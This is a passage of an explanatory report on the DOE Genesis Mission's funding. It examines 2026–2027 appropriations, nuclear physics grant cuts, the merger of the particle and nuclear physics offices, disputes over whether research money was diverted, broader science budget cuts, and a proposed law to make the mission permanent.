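The House Appropriations Committee passed its bill on 20 May 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. The bill allocated the Office of Science $8.525 billion, which the committee described as $125 million above the 2026 level, counting the infrastructure money. It allocated nothing to the Office of AI and Quantum or the Office of Fusion.

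The committee said its increases for supercomputing, quantum computing and AI would support Genesis, and it gave DOE's computing programme about $59 million more than in 2026. But it asked DOE for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. The request was reasonable, since the budget tables contain neither.

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported. By then both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion. The Senate's cap would give other researchers some protection by limiting how much those offices could move to the mission.

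Neither version had become law by late November, and the stopgap that holds DOE's funding at 2026 levels expires at midnight on 11 December. The stopgap spares the Office of Science the proposed cut for now, but leaves Genesis competing with other research for the same money. The new supercomputers add to that competition because, without the $1.2 billion, DOE will have to find another way to pay for running them.

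### The physicists' complaint

On 31 March 2026, nuclear physicists began collecting signatures for a letter that the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics had sent to Congress. Congress had just given nuclear physics $866 million, the most the field had ever received. Yet DOE had recently told researchers to expect cuts of a third to most of the field's research budgets in 2026, according to the division's *Support for research in nuclear physics*.

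The division's leaders wrote that this would end funding for more than a third of university research groups, along with national institutes and centres. They attributed the loss to DOE's reading of an instruction from Congress to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities well, and to the lack of dedicated money for Genesis. They noted that physicists have to run those facilities, including on night shifts, and that many of these physicists come from universities. They also said the community was "excited" about using AI.

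The letter, which 843 people had signed, is good evidence of what DOE told researchers in March but weaker evidence of the causes of the expected cut, because the physicists could not see how DOE had divided the money. The cut might also have changed before the grants went out.

The particle physics budget fell by about $16 million in 2026, after adjusting for a separate accelerator programme that DOE merged into it. The field received $1.235 billion, which was $10.6 million more than in 2025, but the accelerator programme had received $27 million of its own that year. Research took $430.6 million, or 35% of the 2026 total, according to *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, Rameika's (2026) slides for a May meeting of particle and nuclear physicists. The 2027 request would cut research funding to about $284 million.

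#### One office for two fields

The two fields also lost their separate offices when DOE combined them in a single Office of High Energy and Nuclear Physics, shown in a chart it released in March 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*, reported that the fields had made separate budget requests since the late 1970s and had separate offices since the early 2000s. Their interests overlap, but their missions and cultures differ. DOE told her the wider reorganisation would leave the Office of Science "best positioned to meet its goals", and elsewhere cited "synergy" between the two fields.

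It was unclear at first who would lead the merged office, but by May Regina Rameika, who had headed the particle physics office, was in charge. Nuclear physicists might reasonably wonder whether they would have an equal say, although her slides set out both fields' priorities in detail.

The merger came in the same month as the news about grants, so it may have looked like part of the same budget squeeze. There is no public evidence that the merger saved money for Genesis. DOE's 2027 request still lists separate amounts for the two fields, which Congress controls, so a shared office does not by itself let managers move money freely between them.

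### Gil's denial and what the tables can settle

In an interview published on 20 November 2026, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang. Readers can check part of this dispute against the budget tables.

The nuclear physics budget rose by $40.5 million, so Congress did not cause a one-third cut by reducing the total. Construction of the Electron-Ion Collider, a new machine at Brookhaven, received $45 million more than in 2025, so funding for everything else fell by $4.5 million, or 0.6%.

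Rameika put research at 23% of the 2026 nuclear physics budget, or about $199 million. If that was left after a one-third cut, research had lost about $100 million. A $4.5 million fall in the rest of the budget can't explain that loss. So either the final cut was much smaller than researchers had been told to expect, or DOE moved a lot of money from research to something else.

The tables don't show which, because DOE's main budget table combines nuclear physics research and facility operations in one $711 million line. Rameika put operations at 57% of the budget, even though Brookhaven's older collider shut down that year. That share fits the physicists' complaint about the priority for facilities, but it doesn't show how much, if anything, went to Genesis.

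Genesis is unlikely to be the only cause of the pressure on research, some of which predates the mission. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Nuclear Physics Budget Request*, from 2025, proposed cutting research on collisions of heavy nuclei by 22% and medium-energy research, which studies the inside of protons and neutrons, by 29%, while spending more on operations in both areas. Congress rejected the smaller overall budget, but DOE's plan for the larger one seems to have followed a similar pattern.

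The size of the Genesis awards supports the same conclusion. If DOE had raised the whole $250 million by cutting research in every Office of Science field by the same percentage, each would have lost roughly a tenth. Genesis alone could explain the one-third cut to nuclear physics only if that field had lost far more than its share.

Comparisons with 2025 are also difficult because DOE's 2025 total leaves out the one-off money that the July 2025 law gave some programmes for AI research. A research group whose funding fell in 2026 might have lost part of its regular grant, or its one-off money might have ended.

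The answer also depends on what counts as diversion. Rameika linked particle physics to five of the 26 challenges and nuclear physics to two, so some Genesis money returns to the same fields. Suppose DOE ends a nuclear theorist's grant and gives the same amount to a colleague to prepare detector data for AI. DOE would still be spending as much on nuclear physics as before, but the theorist could truthfully say that the grant money had been diverted to Genesis.

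To settle the dispute, DOE would have to publish a list of its grants for 2025 and 2026, showing the amount and source of each, which ones it declined to renew, and which ones it counts towards Genesis. Congress's own figures are much less detailed.

### Cuts across American science

Other critics are concerned about cuts outside DOE. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, welcomed the $293 million call for proposals. But he worried that Trump was also asking Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He noted that NSF had funded decades of research that helped produce modern AI, and he saw Genesis as a useful addition to that work but not a substitute for it. He thought future advances in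 AI might come from biologists and mathematicians who use it in new ways, as well as from AI researchers. An NSF spokesperson told Liu that the agency's work and DOE's were complementary.

The 2027 request would also cut NASA's science budget by 46%, the US Geological Survey by 37% and the National Institutes of Health by 13%, according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026). All three belong to agencies or departments expected to supply the mission with data or expertise. By contrast, the NNSA, the weapons side of DOE, would get a 12% increase.

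These are requests, and Congress rejected a similar cut to the Office of Science for 2026, but some reductions happened anyway. In June 2026, managers in one NSF unit for mathematics and physical sciences learned that their budget for the year was 30% below its 2025 level of $260 million, and were told not to tell researchers. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* reported comparable cuts in many other units, although NSF's total for the year was about the same as before. The nuclear physicists had complained of a similar problem at DOE.

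The laboratories have also lost staff. Fermilab and Argonne offered employees voluntary buyouts after the administration proposed its 2026 cut and DOE changed its research priorities, according to WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop*. Even if Congress later restores the money, experienced accelerator engineers who take buyouts may not come back.

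The Energy Sciences Coalition estimated from DOE's documents that the cuts proposed for 2027 would leave over 5,000 fewer researchers working on DOE science. DOE projected 14,800 fewer users at its facilities. The coalition's members depend on this funding, so they have an interest in a large estimate. They supported more money for AI and asked for $400 million for it in 2027, but they opposed paying for it by cutting long-term research or relying on leftover or reprogrammed funds, which may run out.

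#### Can AI make up the difference?

DOE responds that AI makes each research dollar produce more. It wrote in its 2027 budget request that Genesis would shorten "discovery cycles from years to months".

If research funding fell by 34%, the coalition's figure, the remaining money would have to become about 51% more productive to keep total output the same. That would take almost six years at 7.2% a year, the rate needed to double productivity in a decade, while the cut would take effect in one year. So even if Genesis meets its main goal on schedule, American science could produce less for several years than it would have with a level budget and no Genesis.

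The argument is weaker in atmospheric science, where some of the cuts fall on work that AI needs and cannot replace. Under the request, DOE would end its research on atmospheric systems and close its Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects detailed observations of clouds. Yet DOE has chosen 26 Genesis projects on predicting water supplies, several of them about clouds and rain. An AI model can learn from old observations or simulations, but researchers need new measurements to check its predictions, so cutting the measurements to pay for more computing would be a mistake.

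The request is more sensible elsewhere in biology. It would raise spending on a new microbe research building at Pacific Northwest from $19 million to $35 million, which could ease the shortage of experimental capacity.

Gil often mentions a race with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a better way to think about it. He argued that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely, through skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and industry. Genesis could help with all three. But a country also needs scientists who can use the technology, and fewer graduate places and research jobs would mean fewer of them.

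### A smaller advisory committee

Six advisory committees, one for each main area of the Office of Science, used to inform decisions about which fields should grow or shrink. DOE replaced them with a single committee on 30 September 2025, a few weeks after Gil's confirmation, AIP reported. The particle physics committee, the oldest of the six, dated from 1967 and oversaw the field's ten-year plans. The nuclear physics committee dated from 1977.

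The new committee has 22 members, and the groups that write its reports have six to eight each. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that former advisers doubt this is enough expertise for serious long-range planning. Only eight of the 22 had served on the old committees, and none came from the nuclear science committee or the biological and environmental one. Biological and environmental research faces the deepest cut in the 2027 request, and nuclear scientists had complained most publicly about their grants.

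A single committee does have one advantage, which is that it can compare fields. A panel of particle physicists would rarely recommend spending less on particle physics. But members can only make a fair comparison if they understand both sides of it, and DOE has also given them a starting point that favours Genesis. Rameika's slides list three tasks for the committee:

- rank the new facilities the country needs most by 2036, considering how each would support Genesis and other priorities of the administration,
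- plan the steps towards an error-corrected quantum computer in 2028, and
- write a ten-year plan for the Office of Science to achieve the Genesis Mission.

None of these addresses whether Genesis is the best use of the money. A telescope or neutrino detector could produce excellent science and still rank low because it does little for AI.

DOE may have begun to respond to the criticism. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the committee was reverting to an earlier structure. The change could bring back some of the lost expertise, depending on whom DOE appoints and whether each field again writes its own plan.

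### A law for the mission

Gil wants a law that would make the mission permanent. In June he told Axios that he was having "very active discussions" about it with members of both parties in the House and Senate, but he didn't name a bill. In November he told Wilkinson that the mission could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own". He had been giving lawmakers demonstrations and technical help.

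The Office of Fusion is closer than the Genesis Mission to being established in law. In December 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to write the office into law and move DOE's existing fusion programmes into it. A Genesis law could give the mission's leadership and platform a similar legal basis. It could also fill gaps in the executive order by requiring public reports, an outside evaluation and a separate budget line.

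Such a law might not bring any money. Congress usually creates a programme in one law and pays for it in another, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised. If the Genesis Mission became permanent without new money, its conflict with other research could continue indefinitely.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any Genesis bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. If lawmakers extend the stopgap into the new year instead of agreeing on a 2027 budget in December, the new majorities will also decide how much funding the mission gets.

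The change may affect the Office of Science's total budget less than one might expect, because the Republican-led Congress had already refused Trump's 2026 cut and the House committee had proposed an increase for 2027. It could have more effect on how closely Congress checks DOE's spending. In April 2026, Democratic staff on the House Science Committee accused NASA of carrying out parts of Trump's 2026 request that Congress had not approved. The nuclear physicists' complaint about DOE is similar. From January, the Democrats will run the committee and could call Gil to testify and ask him for the grant-by-grant figures.
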